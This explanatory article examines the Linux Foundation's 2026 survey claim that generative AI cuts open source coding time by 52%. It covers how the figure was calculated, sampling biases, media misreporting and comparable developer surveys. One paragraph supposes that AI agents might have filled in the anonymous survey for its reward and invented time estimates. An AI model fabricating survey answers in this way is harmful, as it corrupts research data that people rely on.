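# The Linux Foundation's estimate that generative AI cuts open source coding time by 52%

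## The Linux Foundation survey and the ways coding time is measured

On 20 October 2026, the research arm of the Linux Foundation reported that generative AI cuts the time open source developers spend writing code by 52%. Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. Generative AI coding tools write or edit code from a prompt. The 52% figure is based on developers' own estimates in a survey of 234 people, not on timing them at work.

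The foundation released the report, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The headline of its press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, rounded the 52% reduction in coding time to "in half". The headline also included respondents' estimate that a quarter of the changes people send to their projects are "AI slop", the survey's term for low-quality, AI-generated contributions.

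### Who produced the report

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit organization that supports open source projects, including the Linux operating system kernel. Rudra (2026) explains in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the foundation set up its research arm, LF Research, in 2021 to study how people build and use open source software. The foundation's report is titled *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. In a blog post of the same title, Hilary Carter, who heads the foundation's research, names Sam Boysel, a data scientist at the foundation, as lead author, with Anni Lai.

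Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, sponsored the research. Futurewei, a technology research company, also supported it, as did two bodies inside the Linux Foundation: OpenSSF, which works on software security, and LF AI & Data, which hosts AI projects. Several of these organizations have a stake in AI being useful to programmers, and Red Hat sells AI products. Even so, the press release gives the growing burden on projects about as much room as the time saved, and Red Hat's Brian Proffitt wrote in the foreword that the survey shows "neither the utopia or the apocalypse" of media accounts. The survey's method matters more than its sponsorship in deciding how far to trust the number.

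### How a change reaches an open source project

Most open source projects keep their code in a shared repository, often on the website GitHub. Anyone may copy the code, but only a few people may change the official version. A contributor who wants to fix a bug or add a feature makes and tests the change in a private copy, then submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposal and may ask questions, request corrections and review revised versions before merging the change into the official code or rejecting it. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, stresses that a person has to read each pull request, whether it is accepted or rejected.

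According to Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »*, a French report on the study, the survey asked about six development activities, and the 52% applies only to writing code. The figure does not cover discussion of a proposal or the maintainer's review, and it does not estimate how much sooner a finished feature reaches users.

### What the tools could do in spring 2026

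The survey ran from April to June 2026, according to *Нейросети ускорили написание кода на 52%. Но у громкой цифры есть подвох* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site. By then, "using AI" could mean several different ways of working. The simplest tools suggest the next line or block of code while the developer types. Chatbots answer questions and write code that the developer pastes in by hand. An AI agent takes on a whole task. Given a description of a bug, it can search the project for the relevant files, write a fix, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, with little human input.

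A separate survey from the same spring gives some idea of how open source developers use AI. It covered people in the projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for running large online services. CNCF (2026) found that nearly half worked with AI assistants inside their code editors or at the command line, where Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were the leading products. Only about 10% still copied and pasted from a chatbot. A similar share had built AI into their project's automation to help review pull requests and sort incoming reports.

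This variety makes "time spent writing code" harder to define than it was a few years ago. A developer who accepts suggestions line by line is at the keyboard throughout, but one who hands a task to an agent may spend ten minutes describing it, an hour on something else and twenty minutes checking the result. That task took thirty minutes, or ninety if the waiting counts, and two careful people could answer differently.

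### Three kinds of evidence

The time AI saves on a task is the difference between how long the task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Researchers can measure only the first duration directly, because a developer who has finished a task can't do it again as if for the first time. They call the second the counterfactual, and studies of AI and coding time differ mainly in how they estimate it.

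A self-reported estimate is a figure that a survey respondent gives from memory or judgment, with no clock or log behind it. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* took about 15 to 20 minutes, according to its welcome page, so respondents could only draw on their general impression of their own work. Such estimates are cheap to collect, can include people and projects that no experimenter could recruit, and can cover activities that leave no record, such as reading unfamiliar code or thinking about a design. They are also the most direct evidence of what developers believe, which affects what tools they use and what their employers buy.

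The estimate is open to error because it depends partly on what developers remember and partly on what they imagine. A developer may remember AI finishing a dull job in minutes but forget an evening spent hunting for a bug in generated code. Across a large group, some mistakes cancel out because some people guess too high and others too low, but mistakes that most people make in the same direction do not. A survey of 20,000 developers would give a more precise average than a survey of 234, but it would not correct a shared tendency to overrate the tools. Selection bias is a further risk, because people with strong views on AI, or good experiences of it, may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

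A randomized controlled trial estimates how long work would have taken without AI by timing other people or other tasks, so nobody has to imagine it. Researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or which tasks a given developer may use it on, and then compare the times. Suppose a team lists 100 tasks and a coin toss assigns each one to "AI allowed" or "no AI". If the AI-allowed tasks take four hours on average and the others take five, the estimated time reduction is 20%. Hard tasks are equally likely to land in either group, so with enough tasks the difference in average time reflects the permission to use AI.

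Many trials struggle to include enough tasks. Coding tasks vary widely in length, and a few very long ones can swing an average. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that is compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If the interval around that 20% ran from a 45% reduction to a 5% increase, the result would point to a saving without ruling out a small loss. Trials also tend to study particular people, tools and tasks, and a result from one company or one set of exercises may not apply to volunteers on an old and complicated project. Trials take months to run and write up, and the tools change in the meantime. Developers always know whether they are using AI, unlike patients given a placebo, so their enthusiasm or reluctance can affect how they work.

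Telemetry is activity that tools and platforms record automatically, such as commits (saved changes to the code), pull requests, merges, and accepted suggestions. It can cover thousands of projects over years without relying on anyone's memory. For instance, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* combined GitHub's internal records of Copilot use with public data on open source projects and found that Copilot raised code contributions per project by 5.9%.

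Repository data measure output and don't show how many hours developers worked. Two commits made three hours apart could reflect three hours of work or only ten minutes. The comparison is also weaker than in a randomized trial because developers choose whether to use an AI tool. Projects that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster, so researchers have to adjust for such differences statistically.

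Outsiders also have trouble telling who used AI. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, examined about 24,000 commits made to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could confirm machine authorship for less than 1% of the code. RedMonk warns that this figure is a minimum. The Linux Foundation survey supports that warning, since about one in five contributors said they never disclose their use of AI. Some projects now ask for disclosure. Zorz notes that Linux kernel contributors are asked to include an "Assisted-by:" line naming the tool and model. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software (2025)* avoided the problem by studying projects where developers had stated that they used AI, but that approach misses everyone who didn't disclose it.

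### Converting time reduction into speed

Some studies report how much less time a task takes, and others report how much faster people work. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and they diverge quickly as the effect grows.

Let *r* be the time reduction, the share by which the time for a task falls. A task that used to take a time *T* now takes (1 − *r*) × *T*. The speed ratio is the old time divided by the new time, and *T* drops out:

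speed ratio = 1 / (1 − *r*)

A 52% time reduction (*r* = 0.52) means a task takes 48% as long as before, so the developer works at 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1, times the old speed, which is 108% faster. The formula for converting a speed ratio to a time reduction is *r* = 1 − 1 / (speed ratio). A developer who worked 52% faster would have a speed ratio of 1.52 and a time reduction of 34%.

| Time reduction | Time for a task that took 10 hours | Speed ratio | Change in speed |
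|---|---|---|---|
| −25% (AI slows the work) | 12.5 hours | 0.80 | −20% |
| 20% | 8 hours | 1.25 | +25% |
| 33% | 6.7 hours | 1.5 | +50% |
| 50% | 5 hours | 2.0 | +100% |
| 52% | 4.8 hours | 2.1 | +108% |
| 80% | 2 hours | 5.0 | +400% |

Some accounts of the survey have confused the reduction in coding time with the gain in speed. The headline of Antipov's article, in translation, is that neural networks sped up the writing of code by 52%, although the text below it correctly describes a fall in time. The page description at Goodtech has AI accelerating code by 50%. Even the Linux Foundation's press release, under a headline about halved coding time, has a summary in which AI boosts productivity "by up to 50%". If productivity means output per hour, halving the time doubles it, which is a gain of 100%. A 50% gain would need a time reduction of only a third. The summary is probably just loosely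 worded, but a reader who took it literally would infer half the productivity gain that the headline implies.

Averaging speed ratios across tasks can overstate the overall speedup. If two tasks each took 10 hours and AI shortens one by 20% and the other by 80%, the average time reduction is 50%, and the two together take 10 hours instead of 20, a speed ratio of 2. Converting each task first and then averaging the speed ratios, 1.25 and 5, gives about 3.1. It is safer to add up the times before converting, because the total reflects the hours the developer actually spends.

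### Why more finished tasks is a different quantity

A speed ratio of 2.1 would mean that developers finish 2.1 times as many tasks only if writing code were their whole job and they worked the same hours on the same kinds of tasks.

If, for illustration, writing code makes up 40% of the time a developer spends on a task, and AI cuts that part by 52%, the whole task takes about 21% less time (0.40 × 0.52), a speed ratio of about 1.26. The smaller the share of time spent writing code, the less a faster tool can add to the number of tasks finished.

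Developers don't necessarily spend the hours they save on more of the same work. Goodtech reports that 66% of developers in the survey put saved time into technical debt (the backlog of old code in need of repair), 63% into new features and 58% into learning. An hour of learning doesn't add to that month's count of pull requests. Boysel found a related shift in earlier research with Manuel Hoffmann, Kevin Xu, Sida Peng and another colleague, which is described on the website of PyTorch, an open source machine learning project. After GitHub introduced Copilot, developers rearranged their work and spent more of their time writing code. A tool can shorten each coding task while total coding time rises, because people take on more tasks.

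Developers can also finish more tasks without finishing any single task faster. Suppose a developer used to complete a task every two hours and now runs three agents in parallel, each of which takes three hours per task, including supervision. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer completes three tasks in three hours instead of one and a half. Telemetry that counts finished tasks would show that output had doubled, even though timing each task would show a slowdown.

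## How the 52% figure was calculated

Developers who took the Linux Foundation survey estimated how long a typical coding task takes them with and without AI. Antipov gives the averages as 4 hours 18 minutes without AI and 2 hours 6 minutes with it. These averages give a reduction of 51.2%, slightly less than the 52% the foundation published. Rounding probably explains the small mismatch, but the foundation may also have combined the answers in a different way. That possibility matters more, because the same answers can produce quite different percentages depending on how researchers combine them.

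### Who took the survey

Rudra reports that the Linux Foundation advertised the survey in its newsletters and on social media, and that partners, including Red Hat, shared it through their own channels. Between April and June 2026, 234 contributors and maintainers responded. On the survey's welcome page, the foundation offered the questions in English, simplified Chinese and Japanese, and invited responses from anyone who contributes to or maintains open source software, whether or not they use generative AI. Everyone who finished received a discount code for one of the foundation's online courses or certification exams. The form did not ask for names or employers.

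The 234 respondents volunteered. The foundation did not choose them at random from a list of open source developers, and no complete list exists. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, so there is no response rate to help judge how unusual the respondents might be.

Antipov, Rudra and Zorz don't say how many answers the 52% is based on. The number can't be more than 234, the full sample, and is probably lower, because a person who never uses AI has no "with AI" time to report. Only about half the sample answered some other questions. Rudra's article gives 119 answers on whether a project has an AI policy and 111 estimates of how much incoming work is slop. The researchers may have asked only maintainers those questions, or many people may have skipped them.

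### What respondents may have been estimating

The same three articles don't quote the question about time, so it is hard to know what people had in mind when they answered. The articles also leave out how widely the answers varied and what the researchers did with extreme ones.

Respondents may have compared how long a task takes them now with AI to how long it would take them now without it. Or they may have compared it to how long a similar task took before they started using AI. The second comparison credits AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, a developer who adopted an AI tool in 2024 has had two more years to learn the project, and would probably be quicker in 2026 even without AI.

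Respondents may or may not count correcting generated code and waiting for an agent as part of their time "with AI". A respondent who leaves out both will report a much larger time saving than a colleague who includes them, even if the two work in the same way.

If people picked a range such as "2 to 4 hours" instead of typing in a number, the researchers had to choose a number to stand for each range, usually its midpoint, and the averages also partly depend on that choice.

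Asking for both times in one questionnaire may widen the gap between them. A developer who has just written "4 hours" for work without AI, in a survey about how AI is changing programming, may feel that the next answer should be noticeably different. Many people would also choose a simple fraction, such as "about half" for a tool that clearly helps, and a large number of such answers would average close to 50%. The individual answers would show whether respondents did this.

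The average also doesn't show how much people differ. It would be about 52% if everyone saved close to half their time, but also if half of them saved 84% and the other half saved 20%. In the second case, hardly anyone would save about 52%, and a project that planned around that figure would be wrong about nearly all of its contributors.

### Why the two averages give 51.2%

In decimal hours, the averages are 4.3 without AI and 2.1 with it. The calculation is:

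time reduction = (4.3 − 2.1) / 4.3 = 0.512, or 51.2%

Rounding is the simplest explanation for the published 52%. The average given as 4.3 hours could be anywhere from 4.25 to 4.35, and the one given as 2.1 hours anywhere from 2.05 to 2.15. The reduction could therefore be as small as 49.4% (from 4.25 hours to 2.15) or as large as 52.9% (from 4.35 hours to 2.05). Unrounded averages of 4.33 and 2.08 hours, for example, would give a reduction of 52.0%. If every combination within the two ranges is equally likely, about a third give a reduction that rounds to 52%.

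This works only if the researchers rounded to tenths of an hour. If they rounded to the nearest minute, the reduction could be at most 51.4%, which still rounds to 51%. They probably used tenths, since 4 hours 18 minutes and 2 hours 6 minutes are both exact multiples of six minutes. With averages rounded to the minute, that would happen by chance only one time in 36. Most likely the report gives 4.3 and 2.1 hours, and someone later converted them to hours and minutes.

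The other possible explanation is that the researchers calculated each person's percentage saving and then averaged those percentages, rather than dividing one average by the other. An example with two invented developers shows how much the results of the two methods can differ.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Time reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 hours | 6 hours | 40% |
| Developer B | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 75% |
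| Average of the times, then the percentage | 5.5 hours | 3.125 hours | 43% |
| Average of the two percentages | | | 57.5% |

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The 43% is the share of their combined hours that the two developers save, 4.75 out of 11. The 57.5% is the average of their individual percentage savings, so B's one-hour job counts as much as A's ten-hour job.

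For any number of people, let *T* be a person's time without AI and *r* that person's time reduction. The two methods are then:

reduction from the averages = sum of (*T* × *r*) / sum of *T*

average of the percentages = sum of *r* / number of people

The first formula weights people by the length of their task. The two formulas give the same result when people with long tasks report the same percentage savings, on average, as people with short ones. When people with long tasks save a smaller percentage, as in the example, averaging the percentages gives the higher figure.

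If the foundation's 52% is an average of individual percentage savings, the two methods give similar results in this survey. Dividing the published averages gives at least 49.4%, so the gap is about three percentage points at most. If the 52% comes from dividing the averages, the published numbers don't determine the average percentage saving per person, which could be well above or below 52%.

Another possible cause is that some people answered only one of the two time questions, so the averages and the percentage could come from slightly different groups.

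### What one extreme answer can do

Extreme answers also affect the two methods differently, and they are common when people estimate their own time. Someone may enter the length of a month-long project as a "typical task" or type minutes in a box meant for hours. In the following example, 99 of 100 developers report that a task falls from four hours to two, and only the last developer's answer varies.

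| The hundredth developer's answer | Reduction from the averages | Average of the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours falls to 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours falls to 20 hours | 56% | 50.3% |
| 15 minutes rises to 2 hours | 49.5% | 42.5% |

One person with a very long task changes the first method's result by six points and barely affects the second. The second method is more sensitive to a short task that went badly, because a time reduction can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit. A job that grows from 15 minutes to two hours counts as a reduction of minus 700%. Researchers usually limit the effect of extreme answers by dropping or capping them, or by reporting the median, which is the middle answer. Any of these would be reasonable here, and each could give a slightly different headline figure.

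Even if the answers themselves posed no problems, the average from a sample this small could be off by chance. Suppose 200 people answered the time question and their individual savings typically lay about 30 points from the average. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly 48% to 56%. With 100 answers, it would run from 46% to 58%. These intervals account only for chance in random sampling, and this sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between 51% and 52% is too small to be meaningful here, but even the wider interval is far above zero.

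Publishing the individual answers would settle most of these points, because anyone could then use each person's two estimates to calculate the figure both ways, along with the median and the spread. According to the survey's welcome page, the dataset would be published on Data.World, a data-sharing site. The Linux Foundation's page for the report now directs readers to the foundation's collection on Zenodo, a public research archive.

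### Review, other activities and harder tasks

Writing code had the largest time saving of any activity in the survey. Savings ranged from 19% to 52% depending on the task, according to the report's page. Antipov describes the 44% figure for reviewing code and giving feedback as a speedup, but Zorz reports that review time fell by more than 40%, so the 44% is evidently a time reduction too. A one-hour review would then take about 34 minutes, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

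The 44% seems to conflict with another of the survey's results, in which 64% of maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors said AI-assisted contributions have made reviews longer. Both can be true if AI helps a person read a given change faster while the changes themselves become harder to judge.

The headline therefore uses the largest saving among six activities. One activity had a saving of 52%, one 44% and one 19%, and the other three fell somewhere between the highest and the lowest. A developer who divided working time evenly among all six would save between 29% and 45% overall. Few developers divide their time evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but a developer would have to spend nearly all of their time on the activities with the largest savings to save 52%.

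The highest of several estimates also tends to be a little too high, because an activity is more likely to rank first if chance raised its average. The effect is probably small here, because the average for writing code is eight points higher than the one for review, and writing code is what the tools were built for.

Zorz reports that savings shrink as the work gets harder. On complex tasks, 21% of respondents told the foundation that the work took longer with AI. This figure doesn't show how much longer the work took, or how many of the other 79% saved time and how many noticed no difference. If all 234 people answered, about 49 reported a slowdown, and the 95% confidence interval would be 16% to 26%. If only half answered, about 25 reported a slowdown, and the interval would be 14% to 28%.

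Harder tasks matter to the 52% because they make up a larger share of a developer's hours than of their tasks. Suppose a developer completes eight typical tasks, which would take four hours each without AI, and two complex tasks, which would take 20 hours each. The typical tasks add up to 32 hours and the complex ones to 40. If AI cuts the time for typical tasks by 52% and for complex ones by 10%, the developer saves about 21 of the 72 hours, or 29%. If AI makes the complex tasks 10% slower instead, the saving falls to 18%. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that AI halves the time for a typical task, because it did so for eight of the ten tasks.

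### How the sample could push the figure up or down

The strongest reason to expect an overestimate is that the people reporting the saving use AI. Zorz attributes the halving to "people who use AI". Developers who tried the tools, found they lost time and gave up on them have no current saving to report, so the average leaves out many of the worst experiences. The 52% figure therefore describes AI users, not open source developers in general. If one developer in five used no AI and so saved nothing, a 52% saving among the rest would average about 42% across the whole group, assuming tasks of similar length.

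Most developers also learn which tasks AI does well and use it for those. When asked about a typical task with AI, they may think of one they would give it, such as writing tests or adding a routine feature, and overlook the bugs they knew they had to track down themselves. The estimate could then be accurate for the task they pictured but too high for their coding as a whole.

Self-selection among volunteers probably raises the figure too, though less certainly than the absence of non-users does. In its public invitation, the Linux Foundation wrote that "Generative AI is transforming open source software development" and asked people to share their experience. Enthusiasts had an obvious reason to respond, and developers who think the tools are useless might have stopped reading at that sentence. But the Linux Foundation also asked about challenges, which gave maintainers who were tired of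 sorting through slop a reason to respond. Their irritation might lower their estimates of time saved, or it might make no difference, since a person can resent other people's generated code and still be glad of their own.

Recruiting through the foundation and Red Hat would tend to reach people who work on infrastructure software, often as part of a paid job, and miss many hobbyists and communities that avoid AI or corporate sponsors. Paid developers may save more time because their employers pay for better tools. But they may also work on large, old codebases that both new developers and AI tools take a long time to understand, which would reduce the time saved. The net effect on the estimate is unknown. A questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese also leaves out some developers who speak other languages, but there is no particular reason to think that they save more or less time.

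The discount may also have affected who answered. A discount on a training course is worth more to someone building a career than to a maintainer with twenty years' experience. If less experienced developers gain more from AI, a sample with too many of them would give too high a figure. The discount may also have attracted people who rushed through the survey to get the code. Their careless answers would make the average less precise, but not predictably higher or lower.

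Some respondents may have been AI agents, which can now fill in web forms. People have a reason to use them on an anonymous questionnaire that offers a reward. An agent has no memory of coding with and without AI, so it would have to invent both times. Its answers would probably resemble productivity claims already circulating online, so the survey would seem to confirm those claims. Such answers could raise or lower the average, depending on which claims the agent drew on. A dozen of them would be 5% of the survey's 234 responses. Researchers can catch some by checking for duplicate entries, implausibly fast completion or contradictory answers, but any checks the foundation made aren't described in the news accounts.

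As an estimate of what open source developers in general would report, 52% is more likely to be too high than too low. The sample lacks developers who don't use AI, and those who do tend to give it the tasks it suits. Both raise the figure, and nothing about the recruitment clearly lowers it. The size of this error is unknown, and respondents may also have misjudged their own time.

### How the claim changed in retelling

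Developers who use AI estimate that it reduces the time they spend writing code for a typical task by 52%. Most headlines included this number, or one close to it, but left out one or more of the qualifications.

The Linux Foundation itself first presented the developers' estimate as an effect of AI. The headline of its press release rounded 52% to "in half", which was harmless, but did not mention that the figure was an estimate by developers. The French programming site Developpez.com translated the headline almost word for word as *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source*, and so presented the halving as a fact to readers who may have read only the headline.

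The summary at the top of the press release has a different problem. It says AI boosts productivity by "up to 50% across all types" of open source development task, but only writing code reached that level. "Up to" makes the claim technically compatible with a saving of 19% on some tasks, although a hurried reader will think AI gives a 50% boost on every type.

Antipov's headline and Goodtech's page description present time saved as speed gained, which makes the effect look smaller than the developers reported. Antipov later warns that the averages reflect subjective experience, not measured performance.

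The headline of Hale (2026), *AI is helping coders save time*, omits the number and so avoids the arithmetic, but it still treats the saving as established. The description beneath it refers to AI writing "faster code", which strictly speaking would mean programs that run faster, something the survey's time estimates don't measure.

Later retellings changed the estimate further. Goodtech's *Dette technique et vide juridique*, published eight days after the press release, gives savings of 19% to 58%, although the foundation's own range stops at 52%. The 58% may be a slip, since Goodtech's earlier article gives the same figure for the share of developers who put their saved time into learning. The foundation's range runs from the activity where AI helps least to the one where it helps most, but Goodtech presents the range as how much faster developers write code when the work is repetitive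 or well documented.

The same article described the 21% of respondents who found that complex tasks took longer as engineers working on critical parts of a system, who lose time debugging subtle logical errors and misleading assumptions. This is a believable explanation for why AI slows some people down, but Rudra and Antipov report only that the tasks were complex.

Rudra and Zorz kept their wording closest to the survey. Rudra wrote that respondents "estimate" the saving, and Zorz wrote that people who use AI "say" it roughly halves their coding time. Both articles led with AI slop and mentioned the time saving much further down.

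## Other surveys that asked developers how much time AI saves

In other surveys from 2025 and 2026, developers' estimates of AI's benefit ranged from about a fifth more output to three times the speed. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. The Linux Foundation asked about the time spent on a typical task, while other researchers asked about hours saved per week, overall output, or only whether AI helped.

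### Anthropic's survey of its own engineers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

A 50% productivity gain equals a 33% reduction in time, but the engineers were rating all their work, including the 41% they did without Claude. For the work they did with Claude, the reduction is about 46%, close to the Linux Foundation's 52%. In a 40-hour week, 23.6 hours would involve Claude and 16.4 would not. If an engineer is 50% more productive overall, the same output would take 60 hours without Claude, so the 23.6 hours with Claude replace 43.6 hours. This conversion is rough because it treats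 the 59% as a share of hours.

Anthropic also asked about time and output separately for each kind of task, such as debugging. For almost every kind, people reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more. An engineer could, for example, spend slightly fewer hours a week on debugging but fix many more bugs. The small fall in time is an average of answers clustered at opposite ends. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to clean up or understand its code. A few used the extra time to test more thoroughly or persist with problems they would once have dropped.

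The company compared the survey with two kinds of activity data. The first was merged pull requests per engineer per day, which rose 67% when the engineering organization adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic treats this as rough support for the 50% figure, but the two numbers have different starting points. The 50% gain is relative to working without Claude, and the engineers thought they were already getting a 20% gain a year earlier. Going from a 20% gain to a 50% gain raises output by only 25% (1.5 / 1.2). Pull requests may therefore have grown faster than perceived productivity, perhaps because individual changes became smaller.

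The second was a set of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average difficulty of a task rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on Anthropic's five-point scale. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers were handing over harder work with less supervision. The transcripts can't confirm the 50%, though, because they contain no record of the same work done without Claude.

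These respondents differ from open source volunteers. They work for the company that makes the tool, have early access to it and did not answer anonymously, which Anthropic acknowledges may have inflated their answers. About half responded to posts in internal chat channels. The rest replied to direct messages, which were sent to 207 people and had a 31% response rate.

### METR's questions about speed and value

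METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that studies what AI systems can do, asked the question closest to the Linux Foundation's. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was three times as long, equivalent to a 67% reduction in time.

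METR then asked the same people how much more *value* they produced with AI, meaning work that they, their team or their managers would find valuable. It asked this in three ways, including how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would have to hire as a replacement. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value produced without AI. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, because AI makes some low-value jobs so quick that people start doing more of them.

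METR's sample probably overrepresents heavy AI users. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR paid most participants an average of $200 each, which may have broadened the group a little.

### Surveys of the wider industry

Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers* surveyed 1,963 Americans with programming backgrounds in the first quarter of 2025. Only about half of them worked in computing, and half used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for two hours a week or less. Those who used LLMs for coding estimated that this saved them 182 minutes in a typical week.

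Rethink Priorities also asked two groups about overall productivity, with different wording for each. People in the first group compared themselves with the time before they used LLMs and said they were now 1.22 times as productive on average. People in the second imagined losing the models and expected to be 0.88 times as productive. If the groups were alike and consistent, the second figure should have been about 0.82, the inverse of 1.22. Some of the gap comes from averaging ratios. The rest may come from experience people gained after they started using LLMs, which a before-and-after comparison would include in AI's effect. The Linux Foundation's question may have the same problem.

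A larger survey from Google is little help in estimating hours saved. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA is Google's research program on how teams build and release software. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?*, more than 80% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity, but that share is compatible with almost any amount of time saved. If 80% of developers became 5% more productive and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be 4%, whereas it would be 80% if the same developers doubled their output.

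DORA's May 2026 report covered the financial return on AI. DevOps Paradox's podcast notes, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), describe productivity dipping during the first one to three months of adoption and then rising. A developer's estimate of the time AI saves may therefore depend on how recently their team started using it.

The first results from CNCF's spring 2026 survey are based on 133 respondents, who were more similar to the Linux Foundation's sample. The areas where they said AI helped most included writing and refactoring code (reorganizing it without changing what it does), debugging, documentation and understanding unfamiliar code. CNCF did not report an estimate of time saved.

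### How 52% per task can mean four hours a week

Many companies track hours saved per week. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, published a report covering 85,350 developers at 435 companies. The average self-reported saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 4.1 for developers who used AI daily. In the first quarter of 2026, DX put the saving at nearly five hours a week for both junior and very senior engineers.

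Saving four hours, or 10% of a 40-hour week, is consistent with saving 52% of the time on each coding task. In the Linux Foundation survey, AI saved an estimated 2 hours 12 minutes on a typical task of 4 hours 18 minutes. A developer who completes two such tasks a week saves 4 hours 24 minutes. Without AI, those tasks would have taken 8 hours 36 minutes, and the developer spends the rest of the week on other things, such as meetings, design and reviewing other people's work.

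More generally, the weekly saving is 52% of the hours that coding would have taken without AI:

| Coding per week without AI | Hours saved at 52% | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.1 | 5% |
| 7.7 hours | 4.0 | 10% |
| 16 hours | 8.3 | 21% |
| 24 hours | 12.5 | 31% |

The lower rows may be unusual. SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) takes the 16% figure from Atlassian, which makes collaboration software for developers. Sixteen percent of a 40-hour week is 6.4 hours. If coding took 6.4 hours before AI, a 52% reduction saves 3.3 hours. If coding takes 6.4 hours with AI, the same work would have taken 13.3 hours without it, so AI saves 6.9 hours. DX's averages are between 3.3 and 6.9 hours.

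In the 2025 survey described in Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, 68% of respondents reported saving more than ten hours a week. By the same arithmetic, saving ten hours on coding alone would require more than 19 hours of coding a week without AI. But Atlassian asked the 3,500 developers and managers about their entire working week, so they could also count time saved on tasks such as writing documents and finding information.

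A year later, that share had fallen sharply. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report on Atlassian's next survey, reports 25%, and InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports 26%. Yet 87% of the more than 1,100 professionals surveyed agreed that AI helped them write and release code faster, while 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code.

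AI is unlikely to have become so much less useful while the tools were improving. Review work may have used up some of the savings, the two samples may have differed, and people may have stopped noticing savings that had become routine. A 42-point swing in one year is a reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate of weekly hours saved.

The next table lists the main results. The last column converts gains in speed or output into time reductions, assuming the same work and the same hours.

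| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Answer | Equivalent time reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation, spring 2026 | 234 contributors and maintainers | Time for a typical coding task | 52% less | 52% |
| METR, spring 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed on their tasks | 3 times (median) | 67% |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 staff | Overall productivity | 50% more | 33% |
| Rethink Priorities, early 2025 | 1,963 tech workers | Overall productivity | 1.22 times | 18% |
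| Rethink Priorities, early 2025 | Those using LLMs for coding | Coding time saved per week | 182 minutes | Depends on hours of coding |
| DeBellis and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 professionals | Whether AI raised productivity | Over 80% said yes | None |

The later surveys produced higher figures, as expected if the tools improved. METR's respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, close to what Rethink Priorities' respondents reported at the time. The two groups were quite different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests the answers aren't arbitrary.

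### Why people misjudge the time they save

All these estimates depend on a guess about what would have happened without AI, and METR's results suggest that such guesses can be unreliable. METR designed two of its value questions so that each person's answers about the past month should match. For example, someone who would have needed two months to do that month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. The answers differed noticeably. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average.

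Some of the time spent with AI is easy to forget because it doesn't feel like coding. Suppose a task would take four hours without AI. With an agent, the developer spends an hour writing instructions and reading the result, half an hour waiting, and 45 minutes fixing a mistake that turns up the next day. A developer who remembers only the first hour will report a 75% reduction, when the actual reduction is 44%.

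The "typical task" may also have changed since AI arrived, which can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose a developer's tasks used to take about four hours. If the developer now uses AI to finish bigger jobs in three hours that would once have taken eight, the true reduction is 63%, but comparing three hours with the old four gives only 25%. If the developer instead uses AI mainly for small jobs that would have taken an hour and now take 45 minutes, the true reduction is 25%, but comparing 45 minutes with the old four hours gives 81%. Anthropic's transcripts are evidence for the first pattern, since tasks became harder and the share involving new features rose from 14% to 37%.

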